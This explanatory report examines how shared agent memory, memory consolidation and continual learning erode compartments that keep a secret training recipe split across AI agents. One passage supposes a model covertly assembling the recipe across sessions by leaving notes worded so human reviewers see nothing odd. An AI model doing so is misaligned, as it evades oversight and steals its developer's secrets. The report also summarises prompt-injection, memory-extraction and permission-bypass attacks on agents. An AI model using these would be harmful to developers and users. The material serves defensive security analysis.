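# How continual learning and shared memory weaken compartments between AI agents

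## What separating agents by context is meant to protect

Compartmentalization means dividing secret information into parts and showing each person only the part their work requires. Intelligence agencies and armed forces depend on it to limit leaks (Fortune, 2026). AI developers can do the same with AI agents, for example by giving each research agent only one piece of a valuable technique. This assumes that nothing one agent reads will reach another. The assumption is sound if agents keep nothing from one job to the next, but it becomes doubtful if they share notes or if the model behind them keeps learning from its work.

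The agents in this report run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's weights are the learned numbers that define it, and normally every running copy uses the same weights. An instance is one running copy working on one task. Its context is the text it can read while it works: instructions, files, messages, and the results of its own earlier steps. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The agent runs some code or a search, reads what comes back, and picks the next step. A trajectory is the full record of everything the agent read, reasoned, did and received back during a job.

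### What developers want to keep secret

Separating agents by context is meant to protect secret algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Examples include a new way of cleaning training data and a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) express the worth of these insights in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Better algorithms alone therefore gave roughly a threefold gain each year, on top of training budgets that grew about fivefold a year.

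Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working model the same day. An insight is useful only to a thief with enough chips, data and engineers, but that thief can use it in every model they build from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before it was published would have gained an advantage that compounded with each later generation of models.

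Weights are also easier to guard than insights, because they are a large file that a developer can keep on a few locked-down servers. An insight may fit in a few lines of pseudocode, and it is spread across code, documents, chat logs and people's memories. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Nobody can lock all those places, so the remaining option is to limit how much of the secret each one holds. That is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the "central organizing principle" of insight security. It limits what one break-in can yield and reduces the number of people who know a technique in full.

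The support for this is the judgement of twenty specialists in AI and security. The RAND team catalogued 44 routes by which an insight might leak. The specialists agreed strongly about compartments, but disagreed about whether the stricter versions are worth the burden they place on a research organisation.

### Five levels, and one researcher's question

RAND's framework has five cumulative insight security levels, each designed for a stronger class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with one request for information at an imaginary company. The company's training-process team has a recipe that reaches a given capability with far less compute than competitors need. Dr Chen, on the data-curation team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so she can decide which data to collect next. With no compartments, she asks on Slack,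 and a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. From level 3 upward, each team's material has a codename, ALPINE for the training process and SUMMIT for data curation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | She opens the other team's repository and reads the recipe | The whole recipe |
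| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Her manager asks, and the other team's lead sends a summary | Her team's material and the summary |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Someone cleared for ALPINE writes a sanitized summary, which crosses a logged channel | The sanitized summary; a pattern of requests to several compartments raises an alert |
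| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Two ALPINE staff approve the summary, which carries a marker unique to its recipient | The marked summary; ALPINE's own data sit under separate encryption keys |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | An office that knows no technical details passes on her request, and two people carry the reply over by hand | The summary; no network joins the two compartments |

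From level 2 on, Dr Chen always gets a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. What stops her, or someone with her password, from getting more is voluntary restraint at level 2, access systems and file tags at level 3, cryptography at level 4, and physical separation at level 5. Even at the top two levels, an attacker with complete control of SUMMIT could read the summary stored there, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they write that such an attacker learns nothing about ALPINE. A compartment that answers questions always reveals something, and its security depends partly on how well the person who writes the summary judges what it reveals.

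The upper levels are burdensome mainly because people remember what they learn. At level 5, nobody in a top compartment may work in another one at the same time, and anyone who transfers may have to sit out a cooling-off period. Staff cannot work on the insights remotely and may have to live on site. The RAND team concede that the ban on working across compartments is especially awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas.

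### Why AI instances look better than employees

An AI instance seems to solve the problem of memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its hosted agents, states that by default each session starts with a fresh context and loses any state the agent built up when it ends. If the weights are also frozen, meaning that no training takes place between jobs, the instance forgets everything, which no employee can do. Two of RAND's 44 routes, former employees and elicitation, therefore don't work on a finished session. Former employees are on the list partly because they may not recognise that something they know is proprietary. Elicitation is the old intelligence technique of drawing a secret out of someone in friendly conversation, for example at a conference.

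So a developer could run one model in ALPINE and SUMMIT on the same afternoon, which level 5 forbids for a person. This is like having one researcher work in every compartment and forget everything between shifts. The arrangement works well as long as the model carries nothing from one compartment to another.

An invented training recipe with four parts illustrates the idea. The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text in training and the order in which it appears. The optimizer settings control how strongly each batch of examples changes the weights. The architecture change alters the structure of the network. The reward design is the rule for scoring the model's attempts at tasks in a later stage of training. Each part is valuable alone, but the four are much more valuable together, because a competitor with only the optimizer settings would still have to find the architecture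 they suit.

The developer puts each part of the secret in its own compartment, a set of information with a list of the people and agents who may see it. Agents in the data compartment run experiments on data mixtures but never see the reward design, and agents in the other compartments are likewise limited to their own part. This is called partitioning, and it keeps any single instance from seeing the whole secret.

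### The condition, stated exactly

The developer needs a property that computer scientists call noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for a machine with several users who issue commands and see outputs. A group of users G does not interfere with another user if, for every possible history of commands, deleting G's commands and running the machine again leaves that user's output unchanged. The definition covers indirect influence as well as direct reading, because any effect on what the user sees would appear as a difference between the two runs. Goguen and Meseguer meant it to apply to organisations that work by hand as well as to computers, so it fits a laboratory of people and agents.

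For a language model the definition needs adapting, because the same input can produce different outputs. Write an instance's output as

y = f(θ, M, x)

where θ is the weights, M is any memory that lasts from session to session, and x is the context. The function f includes the random sampling of tokens, so θ, M and x together fix a probability distribution over outputs. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the contents of the four compartments, and let yᵢ be what an instance in compartment i produces. Write s₋ᵢ for the contents of the other three compartments and s′₋ᵢ for any different contents they might have had. Noninterference then requires

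Pr(yᵢ ; sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = Pr(yᵢ ; sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

for every choice of s₋ᵢ and s′₋ᵢ. In words: replace the optimizer settings, the architecture and the reward design with completely different ones, and an agent that works on the data mixture behaves exactly as before, with the same probability for each thing it might write.

Each output should have the same probability whatever the secret is, because a secret can leak even if it doesn't change which outputs are possible. Volpano and Smith show this with a small program in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*. Two processes run on one machine, and a coin toss decides which takes the next step. One finishes by setting a public variable to 1, the other by setting it to 0. If a secret bit is 1, the process that writes the 1 has extra steps to do first, so it tends to write last. The variable can end at either value whatever the secret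 is, but it ends at 1 with probability 13/16 when the secret bit is 1 and 1/2 when it is 0. Anyone who watches enough runs can therefore work out the bit. Requiring only that the same outputs remain possible would be close to worthless for language models, since a model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability.

The condition holds when the weights are frozen and the memory is empty. We can show this by comparing two versions of the company that differ only in what the other three compartments contain.

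1. The weights θ are the same in both, because training ended before any part of the recipe existed.
2. The memory M is empty in both.
3. The instance's opening context holds its instructions and the files of its own compartment, and these are the same in both.
4. Its first output therefore has the same distribution in both.
5. If that output calls a tool, and the tool can reach only the instance's own compartment, the reply has the same distribution too. So does the next context, which is the old one plus the output and the reply.
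6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the session ends, so the whole trajectory has the same distribution.

Each step depends on an assumption that a developer could easily break. Step 1 fails if somebody trained the model on the recipe before freezing it. Step 3 fails if the person who writes the instructions has just attended a meeting about the reward design. Step 5 fails if all four compartments share a code repository, search index or job queue.

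Messages between agents need the same care. Anthropic's engineers describe a common design in which a lead agent sends out sub-agents, each with a clean context. A sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and then send back a report of 1,000 to 2,000. Anthropic recommends this design because it keeps clutter out of the lead agent's context. It does that, but it protects secrets poorly. A report of that length can easily include a list of optimizer settings, and a lead agent with one sub-agent in each compartment would hold all four reports in a single context.

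Compartments can also leak information more subtly, through timing. If two compartments share servers, a heavy load in one can slow the other, much as in Volpano and Smith's program. A developer who counts response time as part of y has to separate the hardware too, and RAND's level 4 calls for reducing or eliminating shared resources between the most sensitive compartments.

Goguen and Meseguer deliberately excluded the case of a user who infers something forbidden from information the user is allowed to see. For example, an agent in the optimizer compartment might notice that its settings would make sense only for an unusual architecture, and guess what the change is. No information has crossed a boundary, and noninterference still holds. Partitioning can therefore fail even when every compartment is intact, so the choice of where to divide the recipe also matters.

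Their framework also allows exceptions. A policy can let ALPINE influence a reviewing officer and the officer influence SUMMIT, while forbidding any direct path from ALPINE to SUMMIT. Dr Chen's summary is one such exception. It deliberately breaks strict noninterference between her compartment and the other one, but only through a single channel that someone monitors.

### Three ways to lose it

The guarantee depended on θ and M containing no information from the other compartments. Developers have good reasons to include such information, because an agent that remembers earlier mistakes can avoid repeating them. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. It always needs persistent state, which outlasts a session and can affect a later one.

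The simplest form of shared memory is a store of files or database records that agents write in one session and read in another. Commercial agent platforms already offer such stores. M then depends on the work that filled it. If an agent in the reward compartment writes down a lesson and an agent in the data compartment reads it, the reward design now influences the second agent's behaviour, and step 2 of the argument is false. At least the note is text in a known place, so a developer can inspect it, delete it, or stop some agents from opening it.

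Updating the weights during live work removes that option. After a job in compartment j, training turns θ into θ + Δ, where Δ depends on the trajectory and therefore on sⱼ. Every instance that loads the new weights gets the change, whichever compartment it runs in. The second agent never opens a file, so an access system has no request to refuse. RAND's level 5 rule for human staff prohibits cross-compartment employees. Instances that forgot each job could be excused from that rule, but a model that learns from its work in all four compartments is the kind of employee it prohibits.

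A developer might avoid both continual learning and shared memory and still lose the separation later by training a successor on the records. Each session runs with frozen weights and an empty memory, but the trajectories stay on disk. They are attractive training data because they show an agent working on real research problems. If the developer trains new weights θ′ on trajectories from all four compartments, each later instance runs on weights that depend on s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ together.

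Fortune describes the same difficulty for intelligence agencies, where an outsider with the right prompt might extract the contents of any confidential file in a model's training data. One of its interviewees called this a Catch-22, because a model trained on too little data cannot do its job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address training data as early as level 2, where they ask developers to review any use of documents that contain insights and to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. If that boundary surrounds the whole company, a developer can follow the rule and still train one internal model on all four parts of the recipe. A boundary around each compartment would rule out a common successor.

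Noninterference is a strict standard, and an update can violate it without revealing the secret. An update that shifts the probability of one word by a millionth violates the equation, but nobody could recover an optimizer setting from that shift. Once the condition fails, the developer can no longer prove that nothing leaked, and only experiments can show how much of the recipe has crossed over.

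### Who might be after the recipe

The damage also depends on who is trying to get the recipe and where they start.

An outsider may gain control of one agent, for example through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used prompt injection against GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, to extract source code and passwords from private repositories. If agents have frozen weights, no memory and separate tools, an outsider who controls one in the data compartment gets only the data mixture. Once that agent has access to a shared memory store, the outsider can also read whatever the agent can read there.

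An insider with legitimate access to one compartment has more time and attracts less suspicion. RAND's level 3 counters such insiders largely by logging requests, so that repeated requests for material from other compartments trigger an alert. This defence depends on the insider having to request the material. If the model has absorbed the other three parts, the insider can get them by questioning their own assigned agent, and the monitoring system records an employee working in the right compartment.

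If someone steals the weights while the agents run on a model that predates the recipe, the thief gets a valuable model but no recipe. If the weights have been updated on data from all four compartments, that one file contains whatever they retained of each part, and the thief can query the model with no logs and no limit on attempts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that, under the RAND framework, a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks attackers are likelier to go after the weights. But it can set the two levels independently only while the insights are not in the weights. A company that protected its insights strictly and its weights loosely would be worse off, since anyone who got past the weaker protection would have both.

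The last adversary is the model itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists AI systems among the actors that might steal a developer's critical software, alongside hackers and rogue employees. It calls for defences before agents can rapidly improve AI systems to the point of catastrophic capabilities. In this setting, the threat would be a model that tries to assemble the whole recipe across many sessions. The six-step argument covers this case unchanged, because none of its steps mentions the model's goals. An instance with no memory and no outside channel cannot pass anything on. With a shared memory, it can leave a note for later instances, worded so that a human reviewer would see nothing odd in it. Because those instances run on the same weights, the one that writes the note can presumably guess where the others will look.

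## How shared memory carries information from one agent to another

Agents write most notes in a shared memory for a harmless reason, which is to save other agents work. For example, an agent might spend hours finding out why a training script crashes, then write down the cause so that the next agent doesn't have to repeat the search. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments on how Claude models do this. It defines memory as knowledge that an agent gained from experience and that lasts from one session to the next, not counting changes to the weights.

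*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the research, lists four layers of memory. Transcripts are the raw record of each session. Notes are what the agent chose to write down. Representations organise material from many sessions, for example as a wiki with a page for each topic. Injected context is a short text the system loads at the start of every session, so agents don't have to look for it. A fact can pass through all four layers, and it usually becomes shorter, easier to find and harder to trace as it does.

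### Choosing what to save

An agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what later agents will need, and newer models do this much better. Anthropic had several models play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote down battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps it had won one of the game's eight badges and had 413 files, many of them out of date, and it was spending much of its effort searching them. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategy and rules it had checked, and won four badges, while Opus 5.5 finished the game.

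In a second experiment, an agent answered a series of questions about a database. Each question started a new session, and only the files in a memory folder carried over. After each answer, the agent received the correct solution and could write notes for later sessions. According to 杨, Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses, while Opus 5 left rules it had verified, earlier answers, and warnings about traps in the data. 박 reports that among the newest models, memory raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833.

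This improvement also makes a stolen memory folder more damaging to a developer with secrets. A thief who copied Fable 5's nine files would have the strategy straight away, while one who copied Sonnet 3.7's folder would first have to sort through 413 files of mostly useless detail.

When an agent writes a note to shared memory, its transcript contains both the note and the work behind it, so anyone with the transcript can see where the note came from. The note itself includes the conclusion but leaves out most of the evidence.

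### Saving it where other agents can read it

In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosted agents, a memory store is a collection of text files that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. A session can use up to eight stores, each holding up to 2,000 files. Each file can be up to 100 kilobytes, which is ample room for an algorithmic insight. The developer can make a store read-only for a given session, but by default the agent can read and write.

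Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents memory as a way for agents to "share what they've learned with each other". Several agents can use one memory store with different levels of access. For example, a company might let every agent read a common store but let each user's agent write only to that user's own store. When one session changes a file, the other sessions that share the store get the new version.

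The audit log is fairly thorough. Every change creates an uneditable version that records which session made it. Versions remain after the note is deleted, and Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days. A developer who finds a secret in an old version can blank out the text while keeping the record of who wrote it and when.

The log records which session wrote a note, but not where that session got the information. If an optimizer agent reads a note from the data compartment and restates it in its own file, the log will list the optimizer session as the writer of the new file. The transcript shows that the agent opened the earlier note, so an investigator could trace the information back to it, but only by comparing what the agent read with what it later wrote.

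### What happens to the note in a dream

Notes pile up, contradict each other and go out of date, so agent platforms add consolidation, a process that reviews past sessions and stored notes and rewrites them as general lessons. Anthropic's version, called dreaming, launched in May 2026 and is still a research preview. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) describes similar processes in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and in the agent platform Letta.

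Anthropic's developer guide, *Dreams*, describes how a model reorganises a memory store. The developer picks one store and 1 to 100 past sessions. A model reads them, which takes minutes to a few hours, then writes a reorganised store, merging duplicates, replacing contradicted entries with the latest value and adding new insights. By default the job leaves the original store untouched, but Anthropic's reference for programmers, also titled *Dreams*, lists an option to overwrite it.

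The model reads the transcripts partly to check the notes. In the Pokémon experiment, Claude had noted the wrong location for a building and kept walking in circles. A dream corrected the note by comparing it with the raw log, and Claude then got past that part of the game. But a transcript also contains everything the agent read and left out of its notes, so a secret can enter the store through a dream even if the agent that learned it never wrote it down.

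A lesson's origin is much harder to trace after a dream. The record of a dream lists the input store and sessions but doesn't link sentences in the new store to particular sessions, so an auditor tracing a lesson may have a hundred candidates. Anthropic keeps the dream's transcript, and reading it narrows the search. But one dream's output can be the next dream's input, so after a few rounds the auditor has to work back through several transcripts.

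### Why dreaming conflicts with partitioning

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming finds patterns that no agent could notice from its own work alone, such as errors that keep coming up, methods that several agents have settled on, and a team's common preferences. Partitioning is meant to prevent any agent from seeing across compartments in this way. If a developer runs one dream over all four compartments, the model reads all four, and every agent that uses the new store can read what it writes.

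Anthropic's experiments suggest that much of the value comes from combining sources in this way. Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents and met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and search, compared with 53% with search alone. The gap was wider on questions about mergers that required facts from several documents, for which Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports 87% with the wiki and 73% without it. On a task where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki did not clearly help.

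The developer can run a separate dream for each compartment. Agents would still learn from repeated mistakes within their own compartment, and would lose only the lessons that depend on several compartments, though finding those is part of the purpose of dreaming. I think this is the natural choice for a partitioned project.

Running one dream over everything and asking the model to leave secrets out would be a much weaker safeguard. Developers can give a dream written instructions, but Anthropic describes these as high-level guidance and warns that instructions about particular lines generally have no effect.

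A human can also review the new store before any agent uses it, but the reviewer has to know the data recipe to recognise a piece of it in a lesson about something else. In RAND's example, the person who wrote Dr Chen's summary knew the recipe and what to withhold. By contrast, the job of a model that runs a dream is to make the store as useful as possible.

Some developers may decide to skip consolidation. Kumar, who writes for the startup Hatchery, found that an agent searching its own raw event log matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. For strong models, dreaming gave no improvement over the logs alone. If this result holds more widely, every record could stay attached to the session that produced it, so its origin would remain visible. However, an agent with access to another compartment's log would find the full experiment instead of a one-line lesson.

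### How a later agent finds it

At the start of a session, Managed Agents adds a short description of each attached store to the agent's instructions. The agent then opens whichever files look relevant. It can't choose whether to read injected context, because that text is already in its context window.

Retrieval often fails. Lorica describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each attempt. The right rule was available on 154 occasions but was loaded on only 40 of them. A note from another compartment may likewise go unread for weeks. These failures reduce the expected leakage, but developers can hardly rely on them, because someone will try to fix the retrieval.

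Once the agent opens the file, the note is part of its context. The agent can act on it, quote it, build it into code or write it into a new note. Anthropic warns about planted instructions because later sessions treat what they find in a store as trusted memory. An agent would have just as little reason to question a true and useful note from a compartment it shouldn't have access to.

### One note, from data to optimizer

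Suppose the developer of the four-part recipe gives all its agents one store for general lessons. An agent in the data compartment does sixty small training runs and discovers something about the order of the data that involves the learning rate, one of the optimizer settings. The table shows how the agent's note about this discovery, an invented example, reaches the optimizer compartment.

| Step | What the text contains | Visible origin |
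|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Results of sixty runs: mathematics text helps most in the last fifth of training, provided the learning rate is still high | The data session's transcript |
| Note | "Put mathematics text in the last fifth. No gain if the learning rate has already dropped." | The log names the data session |
| Dream | "Keep the learning rate high into the last fifth of training, when the most valuable text arrives." | The dream's record lists 80 sessions from two compartments |
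| Retrieval | The same sentence, now in an optimizer agent's context | The transcript shows which file the agent opened |
| Reuse | A settings file that starts lowering the rate only after 90% of training | The log names the optimizer session |

The dream dropped the word "mathematics", so a filter that searches for terms from the data compartment would find nothing. But the order of the text is part of the data secret, and an intruder in the optimizer compartment can now learn that the best text comes last. Deleting the lesson from the store wouldn't undo the leak, because the settings file already reflects the lesson. The optimizer agent would have chosen different settings if the data mixture had been different, and this dependence violates noninterference.

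No agent misbehaved in this example. The data agent recorded a sound result, the dream turned it into advice, and the optimizer agent did better work because of that advice.

### Why useful notes and secrets overlap

Lorica advises developers to store what is hard to rediscover. A rough calculation shows why this is good advice for memory and a problem for secrecy. Let c be the cost of rediscovering a fact, p the chance that a later agent will need it, and k the cost of storing the note and reading it again. The note is worth keeping if

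pc > k

If q is the chance that a competitor could use the same fact, the competitor's expected gain from stealing it is roughly qc. A result that took sixty training runs has a high c, so it is worth far more to both the next agent and the competitor than a fact anyone could look up in a minute.

The overlap isn't complete, because p and q can differ. The legal software company Harvey told Anthropic that dreaming helps its agents remember workarounds for file types and quirks of particular tools, and that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests, though Anthropic gives no details of those tests. Notes like these would be nearly useless to a competitor with different tools, so a developer who shared only these could keep much of the benefit at little risk.

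However, somebody would have to sort the notes, and an agent can finish its task without estimating q. Many notes in AI research also fall into both groups. "Training crashes on this cluster above a batch size of 4,000" is a practical warning about hardware, but it also reveals the range of batch sizes the developer is trying. A list of failed ideas would save a competitor months of work, even though it looks harmless.

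Better models may make the notes harder to sort. Anthropic's stronger models kept notes of plans and tested rules, and in a research laboratory the tested rules are the algorithmic insights.

### Contamination without an attacker

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often one user's notes change an agent's work for another user when nobody intends harm. They wrote 34 conventions that suit one user but mislead others. For instance, one user tells the agent to count "last year" as the past twelve months, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong number of patients.

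The team tested two kinds of agent, both running on GPT-4o. One answered questions about two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and kept a shared memory of past questions and the code that answered them. The other worked in the chat program Slack and could see the whole history of its conversations with everyone. For each convention, the researchers chose up to three related tasks that the agent had solved correctly without the convention. They ran each task three times with the convention in the shared record and counted the runs in which the outcome changed.

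It changed in 60% of runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% in Slack. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Next, the team had a language model sanitize each record before it entered the shared memory. The model removed personal preferences and local rules, and discarded the record if it couldn't separate them from the rest. Contamination fell to 6% in Slack, but only to 41% on MIMIC-III and 33% on eICU. The model had cleaned up the descriptions but left the conventions in the stored code. A better tool could find and remove a rounding rule, which sits in a single function call. Conventions about how to approach a task are harder to remove because they shape the whole program, and their contamination rate on MIMIC-III fell only from 44% to 41%.

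Yang and colleagues chose conventions and tasks that would conflict, so these rates don't estimate how often contamination happens in an ordinary office. GPT-4o is also an old model. The experiment does show that ordinary use alone can carry influence from one user to another. Its method is close to Goguen and Meseguer's test for noninterference.

The result about code matters most for the recipe, because research agents write a lot of code, and a training script contains the optimizer settings whether or not the note beside it mentions them. The good result in Slack probably wouldn't carry over. The sanitizer removed preferences that later users could do without, but kept the facts and solution steps that make a record worth reusing. With an algorithmic insight, those facts and steps are the information that needs to stay secret.

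### How the connections between agents change leakage

Contamination shows that a note can change another agent's work. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a secret an agent can extract when it tries, and how far that depends on which agents can communicate with each other. In groups of four, five or six agents, one agent received a private document with invented personal details, such as names, dates and identification numbers. Another had instructions to gather information on the pretext that the shared task required it, and the rest cooperated.

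In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read the latest messages from the agents connected to it and then wrote its own. The researchers compared six patterns of connection, including a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the centre, and a complete network in which every agent reads all the others' messages. They used 104 private details and four models, and ran each configuration three times. They mainly measured the share of private details that appeared in the attacker's final message or that a judging model could infer from it.

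With six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25% of the details in the complete network and 13% in the chain. Distance from the target made a larger difference than the shape of the network. In the six-agent chain, an attacker next to the target recovered 22%, compared with 13% from two steps away, 6% from three steps, and 1% from the far end. Most of the leaks happened in the first two or three rounds.

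In a star, adding a direct link between two outer agents that could otherwise communicate only through the centre also raised leakage, from 13% to 25%, though the second figure varied widely between repeats. The choice of model affected leakage at least as much as the arrangement did. GPT-4o leaked between 1% and 5% in every arrangement, and with GPT-4o-mini the six-agent tree leaked slightly more than the complete network. Liu and colleagues recommend sparse connections, but their results clearly support this only for the models that leaked a lot.

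The agents in this experiment passed messages and had no common store, but the results suggest what one would do. Secrets faded along the chain because each agent repeated only part of what it had read. A store that every agent can read and write removes those intermediate steps, so any agent can open another's note in its original wording, even weeks after the session that produced it. If a developer arranges four compartments in a hierarchy but gives them all one memory store, they in effect form the complete network.

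Leakage also depended on the kind of information. Times and places leaked most, while social security and credit card numbers hardly leaked at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. A learning rate or a data proportion looks much more like an ordinary technical fact than like a credit card number, so an agent would probably repeat it.

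## What permissions and labels on shared memory can guarantee

The obvious remedy for a memory store that joins four compartments is to control who can open which notes. Such permissions are old and well understood, and they can protect a note that stays as its author wrote it. But when an agent reads the note and writes something new, someone has to decide who may read the new text. With labels, which mark data with the compartments it came from, a fixed rule determines this. The rule gives a guarantee, but it also blocks access to a lot of useful text.

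### Checking permission to read and write

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for organisations where several people use several agents. Each person has a private memory that nobody else can read, and a shared memory holds notes that may help others. Two graphs record the permissions, and both can change over time. One links each user to the agents they may call, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as databases and tools.

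Every note keeps a permanent record of the agents and resources behind it. When agent a works for user u at time t, it may read note m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Here A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to the note, and A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may call at that moment. R(m) is the set of resources the note drew on, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the agent may use at that moment. So an agent that can access only the optimizer files cannot read a note that drew on both the data files and the optimizer files. Because the check uses the current graphs, an agent that loses access to a resource also loses access to old notes that drew on that resource.

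The system can also redact a note before it enters the shared memory. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of redaction often fails on code, so the check at reading time is probably more dependable.

That check works only if the record of sources is complete. Suppose an agent with access to both sets of files reads an old note about the data mixture, then opens an optimizer file and writes a new note. If the system records only the files the agent opened, the new note's record lists only the optimizer file, and every optimizer agent can read the note. To prevent this, the system has to copy the old note's sources into the new note's record.

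### One service's rules in practice

Software can fail to apply a sound rule. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service they built. It separates tenants (customer organisations) and, within each tenant, fleets (groups of agents) and individual agents. An AI developer with four compartments would normally be one tenant, so the boundaries between fleets and between agents would have to protect the recipe.

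The team set up four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to get all eight secrets. Of these 192 attempts, the rules allowed 28 and forbade 164.

Direct lookup, where the requester gives a record's identifier, returned the secret in all 164 forbidden cases. But these attempts used a tenant-wide key, which is allowed to read everything in the tenant, so they didn't test the finer rules. The team then ran a small test with keys for individual agents, and an agent with no right to read other fleets' notes still fetched one. The service had identified the requesting agent, but its code for direct lookups checked only the tenant.

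The operator fixed the fault the next day, and in a re-test of 96 lookups the service refused all 36 forbidden ones. It now tells a refused agent that the record doesn't exist, so the agent can't learn that it does.

Semantic search, which finds notes by similarity of meaning, returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases (44%), even though each request specified results from the searcher's own fleet. It also missed the secret in 4 of the 28 allowed cases. The 44% isn't a general rate, because the queries repeated the secret's wording, which an outsider wouldn't have, and 80 searches from other fleets in a separate experiment found nothing. Search is still a bigger concern for developers than direct lookup, because an agent can search without knowing a record's identifier.

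To test whether the service could trace notes to their origins, the team wrote 50 chains of four notes, each derived from the one before. The service reconstructed every chain with the right authors. But the test program declared each note's parent when it wrote the note, so the result shows only that the service keeps the links it receives. The service has no link to follow if an agent doesn't declare a parent.

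### Leaving the decision to the model

Some systems give the model the shared memory together with the access rules and rely on it to refuse requests that break them. *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark from Jilin University and four other institutions, measures how well this works. It contains 91 long simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, in which many people write to one memory. At 2,218 points, someone asks the agent a question. The asker may or may not have a right to the answer, or may ask about something the agent was told to forget.

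The joint score is

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

where U is the share of legitimate questions that the agent answers fully. A is the share of forbidden questions where it leaks protected information or fails to withhold an answer. F is the share of questions about deleted information where it reveals the information or fails to reply that it has no such memory. Multiplying the terms means that an agent can't make up for leaks by being helpful. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in per cent:

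| Setting | What the model receives | Useful answers (U) | Access violations (A) | Forgetting failures (F) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | The whole history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| Medical | Passages retrieved with the access policy | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| Office | The whole history | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Office | Passages retrieved with the access policy | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |

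The joint score of 80.1 is the highest that any of the six models reached in any setting, and that model still mishandled about one forbidden question in ten. Policy-aware retrieval made the office agent safer but led it to give somewhat fewer useful answers. In the medical setting, it more than halved the useful answers without preventing any more violations.

Many failures came from indirect questions. In one case, a relative asked which of two kinds of medical chart a patient had. Two of the memory systems confirmed the answer in replies they had marked as redacted.

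Newer models may well score higher, but a benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the next question correctly. A developer whose agents answer thousands of questions a day couldn't accept a violation rate of even 1%. This is the main argument for having ordinary software make access decisions that the model can't override.

### After an authorised agent has read the record

A check at the memory store controls which records enter an agent's context, but not what the agent then does with them.

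Wang, He and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* with an attack called MEXTRA. The attacker could only send queries to an agent, as any user can, yet extracted private records of other users' interactions from the agent's memory. The attack worked on both agents the team tested, and how much leaked depended heavily on how the developer had set up the memory.

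Giving each user a separate memory stops attacks of this kind, but agents also pass remembered details to outside tools, such as when they put a user's home town into a weather search. Researchers who tested a malicious tool in 2026 found that it could collect 80% of the stored records if nothing limited how often users triggered it, and 47% after only 20 triggers. The tool did not break the isolation between users, because each agent sent out only records it was permitted to read.

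The recipe could leak the same way without any attacker, even if every permission check on the memory store worked correctly. An optimizer agent might put the learning rate in the name of a training job, as researchers often do, and agents in the other compartments would see it in the shared job queue.

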